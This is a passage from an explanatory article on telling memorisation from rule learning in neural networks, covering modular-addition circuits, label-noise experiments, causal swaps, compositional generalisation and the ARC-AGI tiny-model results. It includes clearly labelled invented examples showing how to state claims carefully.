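The two methods can give the same answers, so the researchers compared how strongly the networks favoured the right one. That strength should depend on how far apart the two numbers are in the Pizza method, but not in the Clock method. The researchers scored each network from 0, where distance explains all the variation in strength, to 1, where it explains none. A transformer without working attention scored 0.17, and one with normal attention scored 0.85.

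Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are different algorithms. They downloaded two of the networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one of each kind, and looked at all the units of one frequency together instead of one by one. In both, the inputs to these units formed the same flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that both kinds of network follow one scheme, in which each group of units narrows the answer down to regularly spaced numbers, such as about every fourth number, and several groups together leave only one.

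Either method counts as a rule solution, and nobody in this dispute thinks the networks are lookup tables. But the disagreement matters to anyone who wants to identify the algorithm a network uses, because two careful teams studied the same networks and described them differently.

### When every input is in the training set

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, reverse-engineered a network trained on all 529 pairs for a 23-hour clock, which left no held-out inputs to test it on. The network had 512 hidden units, enough to store many answers, so its perfect score could have come from a lookup table.

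Each hidden unit has 23 weights for the numbers it reads and 23 for the answers it supports. Within each unit, both sets of weights followed smooth waves of the same frequency, and the shift of the second wave was twice that of the first. One frequency, two heights and one shift therefore describe all 46 weights. This pattern showed that the network had done more than store 529 separate answers, which would not require the weights to be arranged this way.

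Each of these units supports some wrong answers along with the right one, but the errors differ between units and cancel when the network adds up their outputs. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. Switching off one unit out of 512 should make very little difference in such a network, so its ablation table could show as little effect as that of a lookup network with two copies of everything. The two networks are easy to tell apart by their weights, because a lookup unit's weights pick out one pair of numbers, while a voting unit's weights form a wave across all of them.

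### Swapping internal values

If a network represents each component separately, an experimenter should be able to change one of those representations and predict the new answer. To test this with a causal swap, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies the internal value for one component from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. In the addition task, copying the value for −1 over the value for 3 while the network processes (3, 2) should change its answer from 5 to 1.

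A swap can also measure partial storage. For the input (3, 0), the kernel model with S = 0.4 adds a component value of 2 to a stored value of 1, giving 3. For (−1, 0), the two values are −0.67 and −0.33. If we run the model on (3, 0) but use the component value from (−1, 0), the output is −0.67 + 1 = 0.33. A model that had learned only the rule would output −1. The swap therefore moves the output by 2.67 instead of 4, or 67% of the way, which equals the model's test slope. In a pure lookup table, the component values are all zero, so the swap changes nothing.

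Both inputs in this example are training pairs, so the test works even when nothing is held out. The right value to copy is hard to find because a trained network may spread the value for "3 in first place" over many units. A failed swap may only mean that the experimenter copied the wrong units. Random damage also changes a network's answers, so a swap counts as evidence only if it produces the answer the rule predicts and a random change of the same kind does not.

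*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026, PLOS One) used a version of this test on a small transformer. Each prompt lists which symbol stands for which colour and uses an example to show what a function does. If B is blue and D is pink, the prompt might show that B S D gives "pink blue pink". So S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again. If A is red, the right answer to A S B is "blue red blue". The network got 94% of the test prompts right, and no test prompt had the same combination of colours and functions as a training prompt.

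The researchers worked backwards from the output to find which attention heads (the separate parts of an attention layer) mattered. They switched off groups of heads, sometimes leaving only one, and checked whether the later parts of the network still worked. The heads they isolated carry out three steps:

1. They record which position each colour in the example came from, so "pink blue pink" becomes "third, first, third" (the function symbol is in second place).
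2. They label the colours in the question by position, so red is first and blue is third.
3. They go through the recorded positions and output the colour with each label, which gives "blue red blue".

The network thus stores the function's effect as a list of positions, regardless of which colours fill them. If this is right, exchanging the position labels of the two colours should make the network choose red where it would have chosen blue, and vice versa. Tang and colleagues exchanged the labels early in the network and left the recorded list alone. The main output head switched its attention to the other colour, as predicted. Shuffling the position information at random did not have this effect.

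However, the edit only partly controlled the final answers. Accuracy dropped from 94% to 76%, so the network still gave the original answer most of the time. At least two other heads do a similar job to the main output head, and the edit didn't fully override them. Removing any single head also had little effect on performance, so every head would have looked unimportant in an ablation table with one row per head. Leaving only one head switched on avoids this problem because no other head can compensate for it.

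### Many partial rules

Besides using lookup or a single rule, a network can combine many rough rules, each of which helps with some of the inputs. Merullo and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues describing arithmetic in language models as "a bag of heuristics", and work by Kantamneni and Tegmark finding that language models use trigonometry to add.

Removing a unit that serves a partial rule breaks more than one example in the ablation table, but far from all of them. The experimenter can check whether the broken examples have something in common. In the addition task, a unit whose removal breaks only pairs with a positive sum probably serves a partial rule. A unit whose removal breaks only (3, 0), (0, −2) and (−4, 0) may just store those three pairs.

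Several partial rules can combine into a complete one. The single circle that got 32.8% of the pairs right was a poor rule by itself, but the errors of the different circles fell on different pairs, so the parts need to be tested together. The experimenter can keep only the parts that appear to follow a rule, switch off the rest and test the network on every available input, as Nanda and colleagues did with the five frequencies. If the answers remain right, the parts switched off weren't needed. If some become wrong, those are the examples to check for memorisation.

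### Outside the training inputs

A mechanism that makes sense on the training examples may still fail on others, as the counting network without unit C does on 111. The circuit in the transformer that rearranges colours also had this problem. It worked for new combinations of colours and functions, and a second transformer with a different number of layers and heads developed a similar circuit. But when the researchers moved the function symbol from the middle to the front, writing S A B instead of A S B, accuracy fell to chance. The function had always been in second place during training, and the circuit still treated whatever symbol was there as the function.

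## Networks that store examples and follow a rule at once

Most of the tests so far are designed to distinguish a lookup solution from a rule solution, but a network can combine the two. In the clock-face network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, the rule and the memorised answers coexisted for thousands of passes through the data. In the kernel model of addition, every training answer comes partly from the rule and partly from memory, because of the memorization leak. Some tasks require both. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but nobody can work out "went" from "go", so English speakers know a rule and a list of exceptions.

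A network like this has both memorised examples and learned a rule, so an experimenter can ask which mechanism determines its output for each input. This is easiest to measure on inputs for which the two mechanisms would produce different outputs.

### Memorising wrong answers and still adding correctly

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 hidden units to add on a clock face with 97 hours, using half of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers. They replaced the right answer with a random one for 35% of the training pairs, so that storing those examples and following the rule would give different outputs. If the training set gives 12 as the answer to 40 + 50, a network that has stored the example will output 12, and one that follows the rule will output 90.

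Without weight decay, the network both stored examples and followed the rule. It reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and got nearly all the held-out pairs right. Someone who saw only these two scores would conclude that it had learned addition, and would miss the roughly 1,600 errors it had memorised.

The researchers then looked for the units responsible by scoring how close each unit's weights were to a single wave, the pattern that the addition rule produces. The score, called the inverse participation ratio, adds up the squares of each frequency's share of the total. A unit with one frequency scores 1, and a unit with ten equally strong frequencies scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The units formed a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group.

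When Doshi and colleagues removed units one at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring, the network gradually stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorised but remained accurate on held-out pairs and correctly labelled training pairs. When they removed the highest-scoring units first, the network kept the memorised errors and lost the ability to add.

Weight decay produced a similar result during training. With enough of it, the network gave the true sum even for pairs with a wrong label, so its training score fell to about 65% while its held-out score was 100%. If some of the training answers are wrong, a low training score can mean that a network has learned the rule.

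In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) got four different outcomes by changing only the weight decay. Their clock face had 113 hours, and 10% of the training labels were random.

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training pairs | Randomly labelled training pairs | Held-out pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorised | 0% right | lookup only |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorised | nearly all right | both |
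| 0.0005 | learned | ignored | mostly right | rule only |
| 0.001 | not learned | not learned | not learned | training fails |

These values don't carry over to other experiments. The network that Doshi and colleagues trained showed both mechanisms with no weight decay, and needed a weight decay of 15 to ignore the wrong labels completely. Part of the difference comes from the training algorithm. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that a common variant of the algorithm they used needs about 1,000 times as much weight decay for a similar effect.

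### A rule hidden by stored answers

A network may also have learned a rule that its answers don't show. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks of ordinary ReLU units on the 113-hour clock face with up to 80% wrong labels. At the highest noise levels, the networks did badly on held-out pairs, as if they had only memorised.

Even then, enough correct labels remain for a network to find the rule. The training set is half of the possible pairs, or 6,384, of which about 1,277 keep their correct answer. The other 5,107 are spread over 112 possible errors, so each error, such as "one too high", occurs about 46 times. The true rule therefore fits about 28 times as many training pairs as any rule that is off by a fixed amount.

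Liu and Lu filtered the weights to recover the rule. For each hidden unit, they found the strongest frequency in its output weights, kept that frequency in its input and output weights, and deleted everything else. The filtered networks were almost perfectly accurate on held-out pairs, even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The deleted part, run by itself, still reproduced many of the wrong labels but was little use for new pairs.

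The filter relies on knowing that the solution consists of waves, but the rule also requires the waves to line up. In each unit, the position of the output wave must equal the sum of the positions of the two input waves. The positions did match, and the filter cannot have caused this because it leaves them as training set them. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports the same alignment in the most wave-like units at every noise level tested, although average accuracy on new pairs fell from above 99.9% with no noise to below 1% with 30% noise. Anyone who uses such a filter should still apply it to control networks trained entirely on random answers, to see what score it produces when there is no rule to recover.

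Removing whole units helped Liu and Lu somewhat when there were few wrong labels, but it never worked nearly as well as filtering. This is probably because a single ReLU unit can hold part of the rule and part of the stored answers, so removing it loses both. So the clean division into two groups of units that Doshi and colleagues found does not occur in all mixed networks. Their network used units that square their total, and wrong labels made up 35% of its training set instead of 80%.

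A quicker check does not require knowing the frequencies. Liu and Lu replaced the ReLU step in every unit of the trained networks with squaring. Accuracy on new pairs stayed the same or improved, and the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong labels. At least in this task, stored answers depend more on the exact activation function than the rule does.

Given these results, a verdict needs to describe the answers a network gives separately from what an experimenter can extract from it. The unfiltered network trained with 80% wrong labels doesn't follow the rule on new inputs, but it contains most of what it would need to do so.

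### When the exceptions are worth keeping

In the experiments above, the memorised answers were errors. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* instead treats memorised answers as facts that the network should remember. Each input is a long list of random numbers. The rule multiplies each number by a fixed hidden weight, adds up the results, and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Most training examples follow this rule, but a fraction ε of them, the facts, are assigned +1 or −1 at random with equal probability. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts.

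The experimenter knows which examples are facts and which follow the rule, and so can measure two kinds of error. The memorisation error is the share of facts that the model gets wrong, and the generalisation error is the share of new inputs where its answer breaks the rule. A model that only follows the rule has a memorisation error of 50%, because half of the facts agree with the rule by chance. A model that only looks up stored examples has a memorisation error of 0 and a generalisation error of 50%. If 10% of the examples are facts, a model that follows the rule and remembers no facts still gets 95% of its training set right.

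The theory covers kernel models whose similarity K depends on the overlap ρ between two inputs, which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for two different random ones. The simplest version is

K = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ².

For two inputs with an overlap of 0.05, ρ² is 0.0025, so the second term is very small for different inputs, but it has its full strength when an input is compared with itself. The first term therefore lets the model learn the rule, and the second lets it store individual examples. In the addition task, a training pair's extra similarity to itself had the same role as the second term. By the paper's formulas, the second term makes up about 27% of the total for random ReLU units and about 9% for erf units, which have a smooth S-shaped response.

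A model without the storage term can't keep both errors reasonably low, while a model with it can. Several settings decide the balance:

- Stronger regularisation, which works like weight decay, makes the model forget facts. A moderate amount improves its use of the rule, and too much harms that as well.
- The type of unit sets the relative size of the two terms.
- More examples make the rule easier to learn. With enough of them, doubling the number roughly halves the lowest possible generalisation error.
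- A larger share of facts leaves fewer examples from which to learn the rule.

In one case that the paper works out, 10% of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples for each number in the input. No method can get the generalisation error below 20.1%. Three models trained with squared error, one of them without a storage term, all reach 20.8% when each uses its best regularisation setting. The model without a storage term can't store the facts at the same time, but you couldn't tell this from its score on new inputs alone.

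The equations are exact only for very long inputs and very large training sets, so for a toy task they give the direction of each effect but not its size. On a version of the task built from CIFAR-10 photographs, models with fixed features showed the same trade-off. Deeper networks, which learn their features, recalled the facts and did better on new images.

### Stored parts and stored answers

Memorising a single example can also help a network answer new inputs. In *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained image networks to add the values of three pictures. Most pictures were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from unfamiliar alphabets, each with a value from 0 to 9, and each appeared exactly once in the training set. The test inputs contained two of these characters together, which never happened in training.

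One appearance is enough to determine a character's value. If a training example shows a 3, a 5 and an unknown character, and the answer is 12, the character's value must be 4. A network that adds the values of separate pictures can store this 4 and use it in any later sum.

Three of the networks processed each picture separately and then combined the results using a plain sum, a layer of weights or a small two-layer network. The fourth mixed the three pictures from the first layer onward. The table gives the loss on the test inputs, with the training loss in brackets.

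| How the network combines the pictures | No weight decay | Weight decay of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| plain sum | 0.18 (0.0004) | 2.87 (0.02) |
| layer of weights | 0.17 (0.0004) | 1.55 (0.05) |
| two-layer network | 0.14 (0.001) | 0.64 (0.03) |
| mixed from the first layer | 22.97 (0.002) | 23.65 (0.04) |

Weight decay barely changed the training loss but made the first three networks about five to sixteen times worse on the test. It removed values that these networks needed, whereas in the experiments with wrong labels it had helped by removing memorised errors. The fourth network memorised its training set about as well as the others but failed on the test with or without weight decay, so memorisation helps only if the network can reuse what it has stored.

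Storing a part is therefore different from storing a whole answer, but an experimenter could easily confuse the two. In the 81-pair addition task, only one training pair, (3, 0), has 3 in first place. A network can store the 3 as the value of a component, u(3), or as the answer to the pair, w(3, 0). Switching off either one breaks the same single training answer, so both look like input-specific pathways in an ablation table of training examples. They differ on new pairs. With u(3), the network answers 5 for (3, 2), and switching u(3) off lowers the answer to 2, whereas w(3, 0) has no effect on (3, 2). An ablation table should therefore include new combinations of the training components as well as the training inputs.

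Stored parts can also be wrong. Suppose two rare characters, worth 2 and 6, appear only in the same training example. The training answer fixes their total at 8 but not their separate values. The linear model that Zhou and colleagues analyse reaches the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, so it would give each character a value of 4. These values fit the training example but would give wrong answers for almost any new combination. Their proof avoids this problem by assuming that rare features are so rare that they seldom occur together. They add that memorisation can harm predictions on new combinations when a rare feature has a wrong label or happens to occur alongside another feature.

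### Which comes first

The order in which the two mechanisms appear depends on the task. Lookup comes first in grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues described in *Grokking* (2022). Liu and Lu found that when some labels are wrong, networks fit the wrong ones slightly faster than the right ones at the start of training.

Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute this early lead to coincidences. In clock-face addition, two pairs with the same first number never have the same answer, so linking "3 in first place" to a particular answer helps with only one pair. Random labels can repeat, and in a full table a randomly labelled pair shares its answer and one of its numbers with about two other pairs on average, compared with about 0.2 for a correctly labelled pair when 10% of labels are random. Each of these matches pushes training towards the random label early on. The first progress on wrong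 labels therefore comes partly from weak patterns that several examples share, not only from storing each example separately.

In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) describes a race between learning the rule and memorising examples in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. When trained on a simple artificial grammar, these models learn some of the rules before they start to copy training examples.

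In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) measured both mechanisms in small transformers throughout a million training steps. Their language had 60 symbols in six groups of ten. A valid string had one symbol from each of groups A to E, in that order, and one from group U at the beginning or end. There are two million such strings, and the networks trained on one million of them.

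The researchers converted the probability that a network gave each string into bits, where a probability of 1 in 1,024 is 10 bits. A network that has learned the grammar but memorised no strings gives all two million the same probability, 20.93 bits each. Fewer bits than this for a training string are evidence of memorisation, and more bits for an unseen string mean that the network is losing the grammar. Perfect memorisation would spread all the probability over the million training strings, at 19.93 bits each. Memorising can therefore lower the average for training strings by at most one bit, but it can raise the average for unseen strings by much more. For instance, a network that gave 90% of its probability to the training strings would give each of them 0.85 fewer bits and each of the others 2.3 more.

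Early in training, the bits for training strings and unseen strings fell together towards the grammar's value in all three networks. In the smallest network, they stayed close to it. In the larger two, the bits then fell below that value for training strings and rose above it for unseen strings, most strongly in the largest. The researchers also compared pairs of strings, one from training and one unseen. Soon after the start, the training string was more probable in about half the pairs, as expected of a network that has learned only the grammar. By the end, this share had risen to about 88% in the middle network and nearly 100% in the largest.

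The tasks' different goals probably explain why this order is the reverse of the one in grokking. In clock-face addition, the rule determines the answer, so stored answers add nothing once the network has learned the rule. In the grammar, the rule leaves two million possibilities, and a network can still lower its training loss by learning which ones it has seen. Weight decay might have slowed this drift towards memorising, but these networks were trained without it.

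A conclusion about what a network has learned applies only to one checkpoint, the weights saved at one point in training. Doshi and colleagues trained one network with very strong weight decay. It first learned to add perfectly, but then its accuracy fell to chance on every kind of input as its weights shrank almost to zero.

### Reporting a mixed result

A report on a mixed network should give the share of inputs that each mechanism answers and name the test behind each figure. Here is how this might look for the 97-hour clock face, with invented results:

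| Inputs | Test | Rule's answer | Stored wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,705 held-out pairs | whole network | 99% | none exists |
| 1,646 wrongly labelled training pairs | whole network | 1% | 98% |
| 1,646 wrongly labelled training pairs | 150 least wave-like units removed | 91% | 4% |

The correctly labelled training pairs are missing from this table because storage and the rule give the same answer for them. To find out which mechanism produces the answer for such a pair, the experimenter has to run each part of the network without the other. The network will get some pairs right with only the rule part, some with only the storage part, some with either part, and some only with both. The report should list all four groups, because giving one percentage to each mechanism would double-count the pairs that either part gets right and leave out those that need both.

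If the training set has no wrong labels, the experimenter can make some of the labels wrong before training, perhaps 5%. This tests whether the network can store exceptions while following the rule, but it also changes what the network has to learn. The report should therefore include runs without the wrong labels and compare the held-out scores.

When a rule and stored examples both contribute to the same answer, the right measure is how much of the answer each supplies, not the share of inputs each handles. A kernel model with a test slope of two-thirds gets two-thirds of every training answer from the component values and the rest from storage, so the slope is the figure to report.

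A description of the invented results above should keep to what the tests measured: "After 2,000 training steps, the network gave the right sum for 99% of held-out pairs and the stored wrong answer for 98% of wrongly labelled training pairs. Removing 150 of its 500 units reduced the second figure to 4%." Saying "the network learned addition" would be too strong, and "the network memorised its training set" would leave out most of what it can do. If the experimenter saved other checkpoints, running the same tests on them would show whether the balance between following the rule and storing examples was still changing when training stopped.

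## What a toy experiment entitles its author to claim

"The network learned addition" can mean that a network got 17 training answers right, that it can add numbers it hasn't seen together, or that neural networks in general can learn arithmetic from very little data. Each claim needs its own evidence, and authors often publish one claim when their evidence supports another.

### A ladder of claims

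The table lists five claims, from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The network fits its training set | its score on every training example | it may have stored every answer |
| It answers unseen combinations of familiar components | held-out inputs on which the rival solutions fail, and control runs on shuffled answers | it may use a shortcut that nobody listed |
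| It answers unseen symbols or lengths | inputs beyond the training range that use only units training has adjusted | it may break down further out |
| It computes by a particular mechanism | a pattern in the weights, and a change inside the network that alters its answers as the mechanism predicts | a second mechanism may supply some of the answers |
| Other networks do the same | many seeds, a different design, other tasks and sizes | all the networks may share a bias |

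An author can have evidence for a harder claim about a network without having evidence for an easier one. Researchers worked out the mechanism of the 23-hour clock network, but it had trained on every pair, so they had no unseen pairs to test. Researchers could trace a circuit in the transformer that rearranges colours, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved one symbol. With enough weight decay, the network trained on 35% wrong labels added correctly but didn't fit its training set. An author should therefore state and support each claim separately.

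The author also has to say which inputs a claim covers. Addition applies to all numbers, but the 81-pair task uses only nine. A network with a separate input unit for each of those nine cannot receive a 5, which is not among them.

### Auditing an abstract

Here is an invented abstract about the 81-pair task:

> A tiny network learned addition from 17 examples. We trained it on pairs of numbers in which at least one was zero. It reached 100% accuracy, and its answers to 64 pairs outside the training set correlated perfectly with the true sums. Every hidden unit responded to many pairs, so the network did not memorise. Neural networks can learn arithmetic from very little data.

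The 100% is a training score, so it supports only the claim that the network fits its training set.

A model's answers can correlate perfectly with the right sums and still be mostly wrong. A kernel model with a test slope of two-thirds has a perfect correlation, but only 31% of its held-out answers round to the right sum. The author therefore needs to report the slope, or how many of the 64 answers were right.

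The sentence about hidden units doesn't rule out memorisation either, because the network that stored a table of random bits also shared its units between entries. A comparison with control networks or a causal swap would be better evidence.

A claim that a network learned a rule "from 17 examples" may be untrue. Suppose the author tried 40 combinations of weight decay and initialisation scale, then published the result from the combination that did best on the 64 held-out pairs. Those pairs helped to choose the network, so they no longer count as unseen. A simple fix is to choose the settings using 32 of the pairs and report the score on the other 32.

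Even if the author did none of this, "learned addition" overstates what the network learned. A network that computes u(a) + v(b) has nine values for each position, 18 in total. One is redundant, because adding an amount to all of u and subtracting it from all of v changes nothing. The 17 training examples therefore have only 17 free values to determine. The network has learned a value for each symbol, but the addition is built into its design. It would have learned equally well if the symbols had stood for the prices of nine products.

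The last sentence of the abstract is about neural networks in general, but the author trained only one. One genuine success shows that a network of this design can do the task. It is weak evidence of how often training succeeds, and no evidence about arithmetic beyond these sums.

With better (and equally invented) evidence, the author could write this instead:

> We trained a network of 1,000 weights on the 17 pairs of whole numbers from −4 to 4 that contain a 0. We chose the settings using half of the other 64 pairs. In 14 of 20 runs, all answers to the remaining 32 pairs rounded to the right sum. Control runs on shuffled answers averaged 9% correct. In the successful runs, replacing the internal value for one number with the value for another changed the answer by the difference between the two numbers. We did not test other numbers or designs.

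This version is duller, but a reader can check every sentence in it.

### What doesn't carry over to large networks

Even a carefully worded claim describes a network with only 81 possible inputs. A network can store a table that small, sometimes with smaller weights than it would need for the rule. A language model has too many possible inputs to list, so it can't rely on a complete table. If a toy network turns out to use a lookup table, that may only be because the table is small.

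Toy tasks can also make rules look easier to learn than they are. Clock-face addition has one exact rule that covers every input, but most of what a language model learns has exceptions or no exact rule.

What an author can claim also depends on the choice of settings. In Ootani's digit task, changing the weight decay took the network from succeeding in most runs to succeeding in none. An author could publish either result alone and give readers a very different idea of the same network. An author studying an effect can reasonably choose the settings that show it most clearly, as the researchers at Anthropic did with their copying network, provided the author says so. Results from chosen settings, or from only a few seeds, can show that an effect happens but not that it is common.

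### When failures disappear with scale

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a small network's failure on new combinations that neural networks can't combine what they have learned. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that such failures can disappear when the network and its training set grow.

The researchers built each task from modules, which are tables of weights. They picked a few modules, multiplied each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and added them up to get the hidden weights of a small "teacher" network. A second network, the student, received the teacher's input and a description of the task, and had to reproduce the teacher's output. The student was a standard network of fully connected ReLU layers, with no special parts for combining modules. The researchers kept some combinations of modules out of training entirely.

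Each task uses three of 16 modules, which gives 560 possible combinations. The scores here are average R² over three seeds, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always giving the average. On held-out combinations, large enough students scored 1.00 when the description listed the modules directly or in words. They scored 0.95 to 0.98 when the description scrambled this information or consisted only of examples of the task.

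Students did better on held-out combinations as the researchers added training tasks, hidden units or layers, even though a larger network also has more room to memorise. The number of training tasks a student needed to get above 0.95 grew much more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. The researchers saw the same pattern on a second family of tasks, in which a network had to choose moves in a grid according to several combined goals.

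They also proved that a network of moderate size can solve every task in the family. A lookup solution needs something separate for each combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of modules per task. A rule solution can store each module once and share the part that combines them. For a maximum error of ε, the theorem gives a network whose number of units grows in proportion to

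1/√ε + M,

where M is the number of modules. The first term is the price of accuracy. The task multiplies strengths by inputs, which a ReLU network can only approximate, because its output consists of straight pieces. Going from 16 to 32 modules doubles the second term, while the number of ways to choose three modules rises from 560 to 4,960.

The theorem establishes only that such a network exists. Redhardt and colleagues list as an open question whether gradient descent will find it.

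Size didn't help when the training set covered the tasks badly. Every module has to appear in training, and no group of modules may appear only with its own members. In the 81-pair addition task, for example, a training set could contain every pair of two negative numbers and every pair with no negative numbers. That makes 41 pairs, and each number appears in both positions. If a network computes u(a) + v(b), adding 1 to u and subtracting 1 from v for every negative number leaves all 41 training answers the same, but changes the answer to (−3, 2) from −1 to 0. For this type of network, the 17 pairs containing a 0 determine all 81 answers, whereas these 41 pairs don't determine the other 40.

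Rare modules also caused problems in the experiments, although a few very common ones did not. Lake and Baroni's test with "jump" is a hard case because no training example connected that command to the others. Before calling a failure a limit of neural networks, an author should check how the training examples connect the components, and try more data and a larger network.

This doesn't mean that scale always works. The researchers used artificial tasks to control the coverage, and they say nobody knows which training sets would be enough for most real data. They also cite many studies in which larger models still do worse on new combinations than on familiar ones.

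### Learning from examples in the input

A network can also fail at a task when it learns by changing its weights, yet succeed when the same examples are in its input. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) demonstrates this with a task much like the 81-pair one. Five colours and five animals make 25 coloured animals, each with a place on a grid where the colour gives one coordinate and the animal gives the other. The network sees nine examples, which fill one row and one column, and has to place the other 16.

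A transformer with random starting weights, trained on the nine examples in the usual way, learned them but failed on the 16. The nine examples contained enough information for a network that kept a separate coordinate for each colour and each animal to get the 16 right.

The researchers then trained a transformer on many tasks of this kind, with each input containing the examples followed by a question. Afterwards they fixed the weights and gave the network a new task with nine examples. It now placed most of the unseen animals correctly, at least when the examples gave the whole row before the whole column or the other way round. Researchers call this in-context learning, as opposed to in-weight learning, which changes the weights.

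As a control, they rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that changing either the colour or the animal changed both coordinates. In-context learning then failed. The language models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also did well on the ordinary grid and badly on the rotated one, although nobody had trained them specifically for this task.

It would be misleading to say that the successful transformer "learned the rule from nine examples" without mentioning its earlier training. In the published version of the work, *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025), Russin, Pavlick and Frank stress that in-context learning emerges only after extensive training on many tasks. They had also chosen those tasks to follow simple rules. The nine examples specified which colour and animal went where, but much of what the network had learned about the kind of rule involved came from its earlier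 training.

In-weight learning did succeed in a second experiment, in which the network had to sort 64 items into two categories after seeing 32 of them. The randomly initialised transformer did well on new items as long as examples of the two categories were mixed during training. So Russin and colleagues have shown that training on a few examples can fail where putting the same examples in the input succeeds, but not that weight training can never produce a rule.

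### A tiny network and a large puzzle table

The same distinction matters in a recent dispute about small networks and ARC-AGI, a well-known set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three coloured grids along with what they turn into, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In June 2025, researchers at Sapient, a company in Singapore, reported that their Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 41% on the first version of the benchmark with 27 million weights and about 1,000 training tasks.

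ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published its own tests that August as *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model got 32% on hidden puzzles from the first version of the benchmark and 2% on the harder second version. ARC Prize called the first figure impressive for such a small model, and said that a model fitted too closely to the public puzzles might have dropped to about 10%.

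The model's special architecture contributed little to its performance, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five percentage points. Repeatedly feeding the model's answer back into it to be improved mattered much more, particularly during training.

How the model learned each rule matters more here. Each puzzle has a label, and each label has its own list of adjustable numbers, called an embedding. During training, the model receives an example grid and its puzzle's label and has to produce the matching output. At test time, it receives a new grid with the same label, but not the puzzle's examples. The training set therefore includes the test puzzles' examples but not the test answers. When ARC Prize trained the model only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out the other 560 puzzles, the model still scored 31%.

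#### Replacing the label

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights. The model scored 44.6% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 7.8% on the second. The paper won first prize in that year's paper awards, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested what the labels contribute. They took a published copy of the model and changed only the label that came with each puzzle.

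| Label given to the model | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| the correct one | 40% |
| the same blank label for every puzzle | 0% |
| a random label from another puzzle | 0% |

The zeros don't prove that the model memorised its answers, because a model that had learned the rules would also score zero here. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the label is the only link between a puzzle's examples and its test grid. Even a person who had worked out every rule would fail if shown a grid with no examples and no hint about which rule to use.

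The zeros do show that the model can't infer a rule from the new grid alone. It learned about each puzzle by training on that puzzle's examples, and it needs the label to use what it learned. The networks trained on compositions of lookup tables were similar. They treated each code as a name and still gave right answers to new inputs under that name. Roye-Azar and colleagues hypothesise that the label retrieves a stored program, which the shared weights then carry out. They limit their conclusions to the one copy of the model they tested.

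Swapping the label would be more informative than removing it. Suppose one puzzle's rule is to mirror the grid and another's is to recolour it, and the experimenter gives the model a grid from the recolouring puzzle with the mirroring puzzle's label. If the model mirrors the new grid, the label selects a rule that works on other grids. If it produces something close to a training answer from the mirroring puzzle, the label retrieves stored outputs. Scoring the result only as right or wrong for the grid's original puzzle would miss this difference.

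Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the 40% depended on voting. The model answered 1,000 rotated, recoloured or shifted versions of each puzzle, and its most common answer counted. With one attempt at the original version, it solved 29.25% of the puzzles. Refining its answer over four rounds added little by comparison, since it already solved 38.25% when stopped after the first.

#### Counting the weights

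The labels also complicate the claim that the network is tiny. Every rotated or recoloured copy of a puzzle has its own label, and Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, counted about 876,000 labels for the first version of ARC-AGI. With 512 numbers per label, the table of labels holds about 448 million adjustable numbers, 64 times as many as the rest of the Tiny Recursive Model.

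| Model | Weights without the table | Total | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 475 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 455 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| CHARM | 14 million | 44 million | 84.0% | 46.7% |

The scores are for the public test puzzles, with two attempts at each. CHARM, the system Zhao and colleagues built, also trained on newly generated examples of the training puzzles, so its lead doesn't come from the smaller table alone.

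Jolicoeur-Martineau wrote that the Tiny Recursive Model beat most large language models with less than 0.01% of their parameters. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. The Tiny Recursive Model has 0.001% as many without its table of task embeddings and about 0.07% as many with it. It is still very small, but counting the table puts it above the stated limit. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, describes its size more accurately as 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings".

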